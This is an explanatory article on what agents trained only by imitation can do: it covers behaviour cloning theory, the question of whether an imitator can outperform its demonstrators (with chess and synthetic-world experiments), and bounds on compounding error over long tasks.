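# What agents trained only by imitation can and cannot do in creative work, multi-step planning and the pursuit of goals

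## What training by imitation alone means

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from records of somebody else's actions, such as a driver's steering or a chess player's moves. The learner tries to reproduce that behaviour and receives no score for it. An early example is ALVINN, a self-driving system from the late 1980s that learned to steer by copying a human driver. The large language models behind chatbots begin their training in much the same way, by learning to continue text that people have written. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), lists "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as other names for the field.

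The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things out and a numerical reward scores its attempts. Imitation appeals to engineers because a task is often easier to demonstrate than to score. Almost anyone can pick up a cup in front of a camera, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards good grasps and nothing else. Many systems use both methods, one after the other. Training by imitation alone involves no reward signal and no trial and error at any stage. People disagree about how far it can go in creative work, long tasks and the pursuit of goals, partly because they use the word "imitation" for several training procedures.

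### The setting and the loss

The theory borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning. At each time step *h*, the agent is in a state, *s<sub>h</sub>*, such as a camera image or a board position. It takes an action, *a<sub>h</sub>*, and a new state follows. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks the actions, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*. One run from start to finish is a trajectory, and the number of steps in it, *H*, is the horizon. A reward is a number that measures how well a step, or the whole run, turned out.

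In imitation learning, the learner never sees a reward, though someone can use one to grade the agent afterwards. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the aim as scoring close to the demonstrator on this hidden reward. If *J*(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns, π\* is the demonstrator's policy and π̂ is the learned one, the aim is to keep *J*(π\*) − *J*(π̂) small. They don't assume that the demonstrator is skilled, although the star and the customary word "expert" suggest it, so an agent that copies a bad driver and drives just as badly succeeds by this measure.

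The simplest method, and the most widely used, is behaviour cloning. It starts from *n* recorded trajectories. For every recorded state, the training program looks up the probability that the current policy gives to the action the demonstrator actually took, and adjusts the policy so that these probabilities rise. Formally, it minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)$$

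where *i* numbers the recordings. Take a car at a crossroads where the human driver turned right. A policy that gave "right" a probability of 0.8 pays −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. A policy that gave it 0.1 pays about 2.3. If the driver turns right on 80% of visits, the average loss is lowest when the policy also gives "right" 80%, so with enough data the method copies the driver's frequencies, including those of the driver's mistakes.

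That sum has no term for the consequences of an action, so it measures how much a policy differs from the demonstrator and only indirectly how much harm the difference does. Suppose the policy gave the driver's actual choice a probability of 0.1 at two junctions. The loss is 2.3 at both, even if the turn the policy favours leads into a car park at one and into oncoming traffic at the other.

### Why next-word prediction is the same thing

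Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe generating the sentence "The color of the sky is blue" as a series of states and actions. The starting state is the text "The color of the sky". The policy, here a language model, chooses the action "is", which makes the new state "The color of the sky is". The second action, "blue", finishes the sentence, and nothing in the process supplies a reward.

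Now suppose a person wrote the sentence and the model, learning from it, gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and then "blue" a probability of 0.6. The behaviour cloning loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6, or about 0.62. Language-model developers minimise this same loss but call it next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) state the general result that next-token prediction is behaviour cloning in an environment where every action is a token and its only effect is to lengthen the text.

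The 0.62 is also −ln 0.54, where 0.54 is the probability of the two words together. For a text of any length, the sum of the one-word losses is the loss on the whole text. The training objective therefore fits a distribution over entire documents, one word at a time, so it is a mistake to say that it concerns only the next word. A real network may not fit that distribution well.

Text is a relatively easy case for imitation because the state contains everything written so far, and nothing but the agent's writing changes it. A kitchen robot, by contrast, may have only the current camera image, and a cup can slip from its grip.

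### Where pure imitation stops

A useful test for the boundary is whether anything the learner does during training changes what it learns from next. In behaviour cloning on fixed recordings, the central case of pure imitation, nothing does, because the recordings exist before training starts. This case includes the original training of a language model on human text, and also supervised fine-tuning, where developers continue the same procedure on a smaller set of example answers written by people. It also includes some learning from video. An ordinary video shows states without the actions that produced them, so the learner has to infer the actions, but it is still only imitating if it infers them from recorded data alone.

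In other methods, the demonstrator stays available during training. The learner acts, and the demonstrator labels each situation it gets into with the right action. DAgger is the best-known example. By the test above, these methods fall just outside imitation alone, because the learner's own errors determine which examples it is trained on next, though they use no reward and many researchers classify them as imitation. They can also help diagnose failures. If an imitator stops failing once a demonstrator labels the situations it gets into, the failure came from gaps in what the recordings covered, and fixing it required no reward.

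In adversarial imitation, the agent practises in the environment while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The agent adjusts until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. The discriminator's output serves as the reward, so nobody has to write one. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrator's recorded behaviour, then usually trains an agent on that reward by trial and error. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that an agent built this way can surpass the demonstrator. Because such an agent also learns by trial and error, its performance is not evidence of what copying alone can achieve.

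The form of the loss alone does not show whether a model is trained only by imitation. Zanette (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, derives suitable reinforcement learning objectives as likelihood fitting, the same operation as in the formula above, applied to targets that the model itself generated. One training program can therefore use both human text and the model's own attempts, and training on those attempts is not pure imitation.

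An agent trained only by imitation may copy a demonstrator that was itself trained by reward. In their experiments, Foster and colleagues trained one agent by reinforcement learning to control a simulated two-legged walker, recorded it, and cloned the recordings. The clone was never trained on reward, so it counts as trained by imitation alone. But the behaviour it copied was discovered by trial and error, so it would be wrong to credit imitation with the discovery. The same caution applies to any language model that learns from text written by other models.

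### Three claims that sound alike

"An imitator cannot do X" may mean that no imitator of any design could ever do X, that a trained neural network cannot do X with any realistic amount of data and computation, or only that present training does not teach X. Writers on the subject often argue for one of these claims but conclude another.

An ideal imitator helps show how demanding the first claim is. Ray Solomonoff described the basis for one in 1964. It considers every computer program *p* that could have generated the record so far and gives each a starting weight of 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>, where |*p*| is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It predicts with the weighted mixture and shifts weight towards the programs that predict well. If the demonstrator's behaviour comes from some program *p*, the mixture includes *p* and so gives any record at least 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>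 times the probability that *p* gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss can exceed that of the true program by at most |*p*| ln 2, however long the record is. For a demonstrator whose program takes a million bits, that is about 693,000 in total, or an average of less than a millionth per step over a trillion steps.

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) extends the idea from predicting to acting. An acting agent must not treat its own choices as evidence about the demonstrator, or it will count its guesses as confirmation, so in Ortega's construction only the world's responses change the weights. Ortega proves that the total divergence between the agent's actions and those the demonstrator would have taken in its place is finite. If the demonstrator never acts at random, the expected number of mismatches is also finite. Both totals can still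 be large. The proof assumes that the world sometimes shows the right continuation and that at other times the agent must supply it, so this ideal agent keeps learning while it acts. No computer can run the full mixture, although Grau-Moya (2024) treats Solomonoff's scheme as an ideal that networks might approach by training on a broad enough range of patterns.

A claim that no imitator could do something is justified only if the training data lack the information needed to do it. If a driver never skidded on camera, and two responses to a skid fit the recordings equally well, no method of copying can determine which one the driver would have chosen. The imitator can only guess, with a bias towards simple answers. If the recordings do contain the information, the ideal imitator will eventually use it.

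Training a real network means adjusting its weights, the very many numbers that determine its output. Developers then usually freeze the weights and put the network to use, so whatever it does has to come from one fixed set of weights. It can still respond to what it sees. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that new observations can change a robot's next action without changing the model's weights.

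In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) grants that an ideal imitator could copy a program that learns, but argues that a transformer, the kind of network inside today's language models, could not do so in practice. The example is a game-playing program recorded while it improves over a million rounds of training. The ideal imitator searches over all computable processes and converges on the program itself, including its learning rule. A transformer converges on whichever setting of its weights comes closest, and then has to reproduce the effect of a million rounds of weight changes without changing its own weights. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it supports only the claim about feasible networks.

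The claim about present training is the most modest and the easiest to mistake for a broader one. Sun and van der Schaar write that long chains of reasoning and self-correction are hard to induce through imitation alone. That may be true with the collections of worked solutions that developers have used. But textbooks print the proof and leave out the failed attempts, and a model can hardly copy a habit that its data seldom show. If recordings of people catching their own errors were enough to teach the habit, the problem would have been the choice of data rather than imitation itself.

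Rohatgi and colleagues examined at all three levels how errors grow with sequence length when the model cannot represent the demonstrator exactly. They proved that the data contain enough information to avoid this growth, so it is not inherent to imitation. They also proved that any method that adds up step-by-step losses must, in the worst case, suffer growth proportional to *H*. Next-token prediction, which nearly everyone uses, is such a method. For one simple class of models, they showed that no efficient algorithm can eliminate the problem under a standard cryptographic assumption.

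If one agent trained only by imitation can do a task, the claim that no such agent can do it is false. But a network's failure at the task shows very little until researchers have varied its size, training data and training recipe.

### Which systems are evidence

The leading AI systems of 2026 don't show what imitation alone can do, because their developers followed it with reinforcement learning. Developers now take a base model, trained only on next-token prediction, and add supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to a combination of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes prompts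 and preference data for reinforcement learning.

When a model has had other training as well as imitation, its successes and weaknesses don't show what imitation alone can do. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240, but its training combined imitation with other methods, and it is unclear how much the imitation contributed. The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports "weak novel ideation" and "poor strategic judgment" in its assessment of biological and chemical risks. These weaknesses may not be limits of imitation, because Mythos 5.1 had also been through post-training, and the later stages may have caused them or failed to remove them.

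Better evidence comes from base models, game agents that learned only from records of human play, and robots that learned only from demonstrations. AlphaGo and AlphaStar, DeepMind's programs for Go and StarCraft, started from such records and then trained by reinforcement learning, so only their early networks count. Similarly, a robot that learned from demonstrations no longer counts once it has practiced in a simulator.

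Even base models have become harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that the training data for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 include synthetic data generated by other models, so some of what a recent base model imitates may come from models trained with rewards. Older base models are cleaner examples of human imitation, but they are also smaller and weaker. When one of them fails at a task, its size is as plausible an explanation as its training method.

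## Whether an imitator can outperform the people it copies

A common argument against pure imitation is that an agent trained to reproduce human behaviour will also reproduce human mistakes, so it can at best match the people it copies. The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make a cautious version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but think it unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They also warn that an agent may inherit errors from the reasoning it copies. For example, an agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits.

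How far the argument holds depends partly on what "better" means. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes several standards: an imitator might make smaller errors than people make on average, make smaller errors than the best single person, or beat whoever is best on each question. Most of the research is about whether it can beat the best single person.

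### A faithful copy scores the average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) turned the common argument into a theorem in *Transcendence*. Several demonstrators answer questions, and each possible answer has a hidden reward. The theorem assumes that all the demonstrators face the same mix of questions, that every possible question has some chance of appearing in training, and that each training example comes from a demonstrator chosen at random with equal probability, regardless of the question. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy, so it fits the data perfectly. It answers by sampling from the probabilities it has learned.

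Under these assumptions, the policy with the lowest loss is the plain average of the demonstrators' policies. If three chess players would make a certain knight move with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the imitator makes it with probability 0.6. A policy's expected score is the score of each answer multiplied by its probability, all added up, so averaging the probabilities also averages the scores. With *k* demonstrators, and *J* again standing for the average score:

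$$J(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(\pi_i) \;\le\; \max_i J(\pi_i)$$

An imitator whose score is the average of its demonstrators' scores cannot beat the best demonstrator, and it usually does worse. For example, if three demonstrators score 50, 60 and 70, the imitator scores 60.

No amount of data or computation can raise this limit, because the proof already assumes a perfect learner. But the limit applies only if all the proof's assumptions hold, and developers routinely violate the assumption that answers are drawn at random.

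### Turning the copy into a vote

Low-temperature sampling makes an imitator choose its most likely answers even more often. A program usually does this by raising each learned probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. If the imitator gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 raises the 0.6 to 0.69, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.98. Near zero, the imitator almost always gives the more likely answer. Nobody retrains the network or scores its answers, so its training is still imitation alone.

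Three demonstrators might each answer 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. On each question, the imitator learns what share of them say yes. If it answers at random in those proportions, it is right 60% of the time, as the theorem requires. If it always gives the more likely answer, it follows the majority, so it is right whenever at least two demonstrators are. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, for a total of 64.8%. With 101 such demonstrators, the figure would be about 98%. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, an imitator outperforms the best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most likely answer.

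The effect can also occur with a single demonstrator, such as one who knows every answer but sometimes slips and picks at random. Given enough recordings, the right answer is the most frequent one on every question, so an imitator that always chooses the most frequent answer makes no mistakes.

The gain disappears if the three demonstrators in the example all get the same questions wrong, because the majority is then wrong on those questions too and the imitator stays at 60%. If they take half their answers from a common source and answer the rest independently, the imitator reaches 62.4%. Voting can also lower accuracy. If three independent demonstrators are each right on 40% of questions, their majority is right on only 35.2%.

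There is evidence that language models, which learn from overlapping text, often make the same errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a vote across different models selected better answers than a vote within one model, because different models' errors were less correlated. The errors they shared still set a minimum error rate for the vote. Many of these models were not trained by imitation alone, but the arithmetic of voting is the same for models that were.

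A vote also cannot correct a wrong majority. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses methods that train a model further towards its own most common answer to a single question. If that answer starts with a probability of at least 75% and the model produces 32 samples per round, the answer has at least a 98% chance of remaining the most common through ten rounds, whether or not it is correct.

### The chess experiment

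Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess, an online chess server. They drew three training sets from about a billion games played in 2023, one each for players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500. A chess rating estimates a player's strength from results, and higher is better.

Each network had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in plain-text transcripts of games. It was given no board or list of rules, so it had to learn even the legal moves from the transcripts. The transcripts included each game's result, but the training gave no extra weight to the winner's moves. To get a rating, each network played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

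At a temperature of 0.001, which effectively means always playing the most likely move, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. They exceeded the rating caps on their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its cap.

Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. The researchers used Stockfish to compare the moves the 1000-capped network played at low temperature with those it would have drawn at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised the network's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players are often said to play, making reasonable moves for a while and then blundering. If different players blunder in different ways, the network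 will give each blunder a low probability and rarely play it at low temperature.

There is rarely a literal vote, though, because almost every position after about move 15 is new. The network has to recognise similar positions and pool the moves people chose in them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it will, so the result is more impressive than the arithmetic alone would suggest.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity in the data. In positions that came up more than 100 times, they found that players' moves were most varied in the 1000 set and least varied in the 1500 set. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Most players at 1500 presumably miss the same things.

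That explanation is plausible, but it rests on three training sets. None of the networks got far beyond 1500, which would also happen if a network of this size couldn't play much better than that from text alone. A later chess imitator, *CHSM8* (2026), beat the 1500-capped network by about 363 rating points, but it learned from stronger players, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

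In the same work, copies of a version of *CHSM8* were fine-tuned on the games of 14 individual players, ten of them among today's best and four historical. Most of the copies became slightly better at predicting their player's moves, but their playing strength changed by no more than 40 points in either direction. The main system was only about 100 points stronger than a program set to imitate players rated 2000, so there was plenty of room to improve. Training on the games of far stronger players barely helped, presumably because a grandmaster's moves depend on calculation that the network could not reproduce. An imitator can therefore fall well short of the person it copies for reasons unrelated to averaging.

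### Larger language models

Researchers have since tried the same approach on language models with billions of parameters. Nobody knows how well the people who wrote a model's training text would do on a given exam, so these tests compare a model with itself at different settings. They can show that removing errors helps, but not that the model outperforms the people it copies. Zhang and colleagues ran one such test on models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters and found that lower temperatures improved the models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages.

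Changing how a model's answers are sampled can greatly improve its accuracy. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 competition mathematics problems. The model solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling and 69.0% at a low temperature. A method that favours solutions that are probable as a whole, instead of probable words one at a time, raised this to 74.8%.

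Low-temperature sampling can miss a model's most probable solution because it favours the more probable opening. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to an opening that leads to one solution, and 60% to another that leads to three solutions, at 20% each. Low-temperature sampling favours the second opening, although the most probable complete solution starts with the first. Karan and Du's program finds such solutions by repeatedly rewriting part of a draft and tending to keep the version to which the model gives a higher overall probability. It generates almost nine times as much text as ordinary sampling.

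The whole-solution method helps less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It added only about 2.5 percentage points on the same 500 problems, although their baseline already used a temperature of 0.6, which had probably captured some of the gain. On AIME, a harder competition, the method gave no consistent improvement, and the 8-billion-parameter model did better by choosing the most likely word fragment at each step. Training with a reward did raise AIME scores.

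Results on the easier problems suggest why. The smaller model solved 400 of the 500 at least once in eight attempts with the whole-solution method, and 408 without it. The method made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but did not help it solve new ones.

*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) illustrates this limit by sorting a model's errors according to what it takes to correct them. A lower temperature removes some errors, and a majority vote over several answers removes others. Sometimes a correct answer appears among the samples but loses the vote, and only someone who already has the reference answer can pick it out. When every sample is wrong, the correction has to come from information outside the model.

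### Specialists and combined knowledge

Removing errors is only one way an imitator can outperform its best demonstrator. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three, which they call denoising, selection and generalisation. To test them, they built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts that no language model could have been trained on before. Simulated demonstrators with partial knowledge of this world wrote paragraphs about it, and language models were trained to predict the text.

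Denoising works like a majority vote, and it requires that the demonstrators' errors don't coincide. In one test, each demonstrator knew 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. About 20 of the 100 demonstrators agreed on the correct answer, while the errors of the other 80 were spread over many possible answers, so the correct answer could be the most common one without a majority. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the demonstrators' own.

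Selection can let an imitator outperform the people it copies when they write mostly about what they know, because they are then not equally likely to supply the example on every question. Suppose a doctor is right on 90% of medical questions and 50% of legal ones, and the reverse is true of a lawyer. Each would score 70% on a test with equal numbers of both. If they wrote equally often about everything, a faithful imitator would also score 70%. But if the doctor wrote 90% of the medical text and the lawyer 90% of the legal text, the imitator would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of questions, beating both of them without lowering the temperature.

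For two demonstrators *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that the imitator can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where *r<sub>a</sub>*(*x*) is the score that *a* earns on question *x* on average, *g<sub>a</sub>*(*x*) is the share of the training text on that question that *a* wrote, and the expectation runs over the test questions. In words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. For the doctor and the lawyer the value is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. In the fictional world, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each demonstrator knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough demonstrators and they kept mostly to their own areas. The more strictly they kept to them, the higher the accuracy.

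A chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law, probably because the people who write about each subject tend to be those who know it. Cunningham says that a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist because hydrologists write much of the text about water. The same selection of writers makes it answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. An imitator may do worse than the average person on topics where the least accurate people write the most, as with some conspiracy theories.

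Generalisation concerns questions that no demonstrator could answer. In the fictional world, one demonstrator might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another might know who governed Galadron Abyss. Neither could say who governed the place where Glimmerhold died, because that is a two-step fact that combines what each of them knows. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on millions of paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single demonstrator knew in full. They then tested it on two-step facts that combined the knowledge of two demonstrators.

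The model answered 34% of these correctly. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%, so the model combined facts that no single demonstrator had put together, but not often. It could recall almost all the single facts. More two-step examples in training raised the score steadily, and more varied phrasing of the single facts raised it to 37%. When the model learned to write down the intermediate step first (here, the name Galadron Abyss), it scored more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the step down turns generalisation into selection, because for each half of the question, some demonstrator knows the answer.

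They explain the condition for generalisation through a preference for simplicity. A learner could memorise every two-step fact, or it could store the single facts and a rule for chaining them. The rule becomes simpler once the number of two-step examples exceeds the number of single facts plus a fixed amount for the chaining. The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so unless that fixed amount was large, an ideal learner with this preference would have found the rule and answered everything. The data contained the necessary information, so the low score is a limit of the trained network. Writing down the intermediate step raised the score, which shows that changing the examples can partly overcome this limit.

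### Patterns that no demonstrator noticed

Abreu and colleagues' framework does not cover what they call skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability that none of the people it copies had. A model that combines two people's facts still depends on each person having known their part. Originality is a separate matter, since an answer can be accurate without being new. Zhang and colleagues similarly caution that the removal of errors in their chess result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

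One argument that an imitator could in principle outperform the people it copies is that people record things they do not understand. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who logged the positions of the planets without finding the laws behind them. Because the planets determined what Brahe wrote, an AI predicting the next entry in his journal would do better if it worked out how planets move, and predicting the entries perfectly would require understanding this better than Brahe did. The same page also cites AlphaGo, but that program learned from self-play as well as human games.

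Cunningham makes a similar point by comparing two prompts for a language model. A model asked where Venus will be on 16 June should answer as a person would, with a person's errors, but if it is given the opening of an observation record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should predict what the observer would have seen. This also narrows Silver and Sutton's objection. An imitator of ancient writers would probably explain an eclipse by spirits, because the writers did, yet it might still predict the date of the next eclipse better than they could. It could not learn about anything that had left no trace in their records, and Silver and Sutton's case for learning from direct interaction with the world is much stronger there.

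There is little evidence that real networks do this. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people by finding a pattern they had missed. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language models trained on orbital trajectories fail to apply Newtonian mechanics, even though the trajectories follow from it.

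## How small errors grow over long tasks

In a long task, unlike an exam with fixed questions, each action an imitator takes helps determine the situation it faces next. If a driving agent trained on recordings of a human driver steers slightly too far left, the car ends up nearer the edge of the road than the human driver ever was. The recordings contain few examples of what to do there, so the agent's next action is more likely to be wrong too, and a second mistake can take the car somewhere even less familiar. Researchers call this compounding error and often blame it when agents trained by imitation fail at long tasks.

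Proven results on how the damage from small errors grows with the length of a task range from no growth to exponential growth. They differ because they rest on different assumptions about the imitator, the recordings and the environment.

### The classic bound

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived the best-known bound in 2010. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. In the states the demonstrator visits, the imitator picks a wrong action with average probability ε.

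Now start both of them from the same state. Until the imitator's first mistake they pass through the same states, so the error rate ε applies. Over *H* steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most *H*ε, the sum of the chances at each step. After the mistake, ε is no guide, because nobody has measured the imitator's error rate in the states that follow. The proof therefore assumes the worst, which is that a run with a mistake loses all its reward, at most *H*:

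$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; H\varepsilon \times H \;=\; \varepsilon H^2$$

With an error rate of 0.0001 and a task of 1,000 steps, the chance of a mistake is at most 10%, and the loss is at most 100 reward units out of 1,000. If a mistake lost the agent only the reward for that step, the total loss would be at most ε*H*, or 0.1. Errors add up this way over 1,000 separate questions, where a wrong answer to one doesn't affect the others. Doubling the task to 2,000 steps raises the quadratic bound to 400 and the linear one to 0.2.

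The bound is a maximum, and even a very fragile imitator may lose less. One that earned nothing from its first mistake onwards would lose about 48 units on average in the 1,000-step task, because it would usually have earned something before that mistake. But Ross and Bagnell also found tasks with only three states in which the loss grows with the square of the task's length. The average error rate on the states the demonstrator visits therefore cannot justify a much tighter bound for all tasks.

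### Labels for the imitator's own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell published DAgger, the labelling method mentioned earlier, with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011. The demonstrator labels the situations the imitator gets into, and after each round of attempts the program adds these labels to the data and retrains the imitator. This lets a driver who never strays towards the verge still show how to steer away from it.

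How much this helps depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. The recoverability parameter, μ, is the most that the expected total reward can fall if the agent takes one wrong action and the demonstrator then takes over for the rest of the run. If ε now stands for the error rate in the states the imitator itself reaches, the loss is at most μ*H*ε.

If the demonstrator can steer a drifting car back and lose one unit of reward, μ is 1 and the bound in the example is 0.1. If one wrong action at the start can send the car over a cliff, μ is 1,000, the bound is 100 again, and a label for the mistake comes too late to help.

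### How the penalty for length can disappear

Foster and colleagues found that when the imitator can represent the demonstrator's policy, copying fixed recordings is often not inherently worse than DAgger over long tasks, although earlier results seemed to show that it was. They reached this result by counting whole runs instead of single steps.

Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in 1% of runs. The chance that it matches every action in 2,000 independent recordings is 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, or about two in a billion. Even if a million candidates depart that often, the chance that any of them fits all the recordings is about 0.2%. A policy that fits them all almost certainly departs from the demonstrator in fewer than 1% of runs, so it loses less than 1% of the largest possible total reward. The calculation does not depend on the number of steps in a run.

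For a demonstrator that never acts at random, the full theorem is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *R* is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the imitator could represent, *n* is the number of recordings, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If the only reward is one point for finishing the task, *R* is 1 and length makes no difference. If every step can earn a point, *R* equals *H* and the loss grows linearly.

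The older derivation is correct, but it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together here. It assumes both that mistakes are spread thinly, spoiling as many runs as possible, and that the error rate per step is as high as the limited data allow. The recordings would reveal an imitator's mistakes sooner if they were spread over many runs, and mistakes concentrated in a few runs would leave the other runs unharmed.

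The result requires the imitator to use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern networks do. With a separate policy for each step, ln |Π| grows with *H*, the quadratic penalty returns, and DAgger can keep its advantage. The choice of loss also matters. If training leaves some error, the task's length can multiply that error when the program minimises a plain count of wrong actions, but not when it minimises the logarithmic loss.

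Another difficulty is that human demonstrators don't always do the same thing in the same situation. If the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the task's length, *H*, even for a network with shared parameters. Foster and colleagues proved that DAgger-style labels cannot remove this worst case either. The number grows only linearly with *H* if no single action changes the expected total reward by much.

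Researchers tested the theory on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They varied the length of the runs from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average stayed the same. As runs got longer, the gap between the demonstrator and its clone barely changed on Walker2d and shrank slightly on BeamRider, possibly because longer runs contain more examples.

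In another task, however, a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, and its clone fell further behind as the sequences got longer. Performance also fell slightly with length in a task where a car had to avoid obstacles. Foster and colleagues attribute both results to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complex as the task gets longer. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the network's weights, did rise with length, much more for the brackets than for the car.

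In all four tests, each clone had the same architecture as the network it copied, so some setting of its weights was certain to reproduce the demonstrator. This favoured imitation, because no such setting is guaranteed to exist when the demonstrator is a person.

### When the guarantees' assumptions fail

If no setting of the weights reproduces the demonstrator, the model is misspecified, and long tasks can become harder for a different reason. Suppose the best policy a network can represent still errs in 0.0001 of the demonstrator's states. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee for cloning that counts wrong actions becomes

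$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; RH\left(\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + 0.0001\right)$$

More recordings shrink the first term in the brackets but not the second, which only a more expressive network can reduce. In a 1,000-step task with one reward unit available at each step, the second term contributes 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.0001, or 100 reward units.

The logarithmic loss avoids this multiplication if the mismatch is small under a stricter measure that compares whole runs. In general, though, next-token prediction with this loss can still lead to growth proportional to *H*, as the result from Rohatgi and colleagues described earlier shows.

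Poor results on long tasks therefore do not prove that an imitator strayed into unfamiliar states, because it may be too small to copy its demonstrator. Developers often create this situation on purpose by training a small language model on the output of a large one.

Access to the demonstrator during training can help here, for reasons that have little to do with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues built a two-step example in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but the right second action is easy to learn. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger, which can consult the demonstrator during training, can get the first action wrong and learn how to correct it with the second.

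*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a general method called OVI. It needs a network that can represent the total reward to expect if the demonstrator takes over after each action, but the network doesn't have to be able to represent the demonstrator's choices. When several actions are equally good and the demonstrator picks among them by some intricate habit, a small network can ignore the habit and still score as well as the demonstrator.

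OVI trains a policy for each step in order, starting with the first. At each step, the policies already trained bring the agent to new states, and the demonstrator supplies actions for those states. OVI has no rewards to learn from, so it searches for a policy that would not score much below the demonstrator under any value function its network could represent.

Viano and colleagues also proved that learning from fixed recordings cannot provide the same guarantee under the same assumption. In their simulations, OVI outperformed cloning and DAgger, by the largest margins when the learner's network was much narrower than the demonstrator's. But the number of labels in their guarantee grows with the fifth power of *H*, so the evidence for the method is much stronger for small networks than for long tasks.

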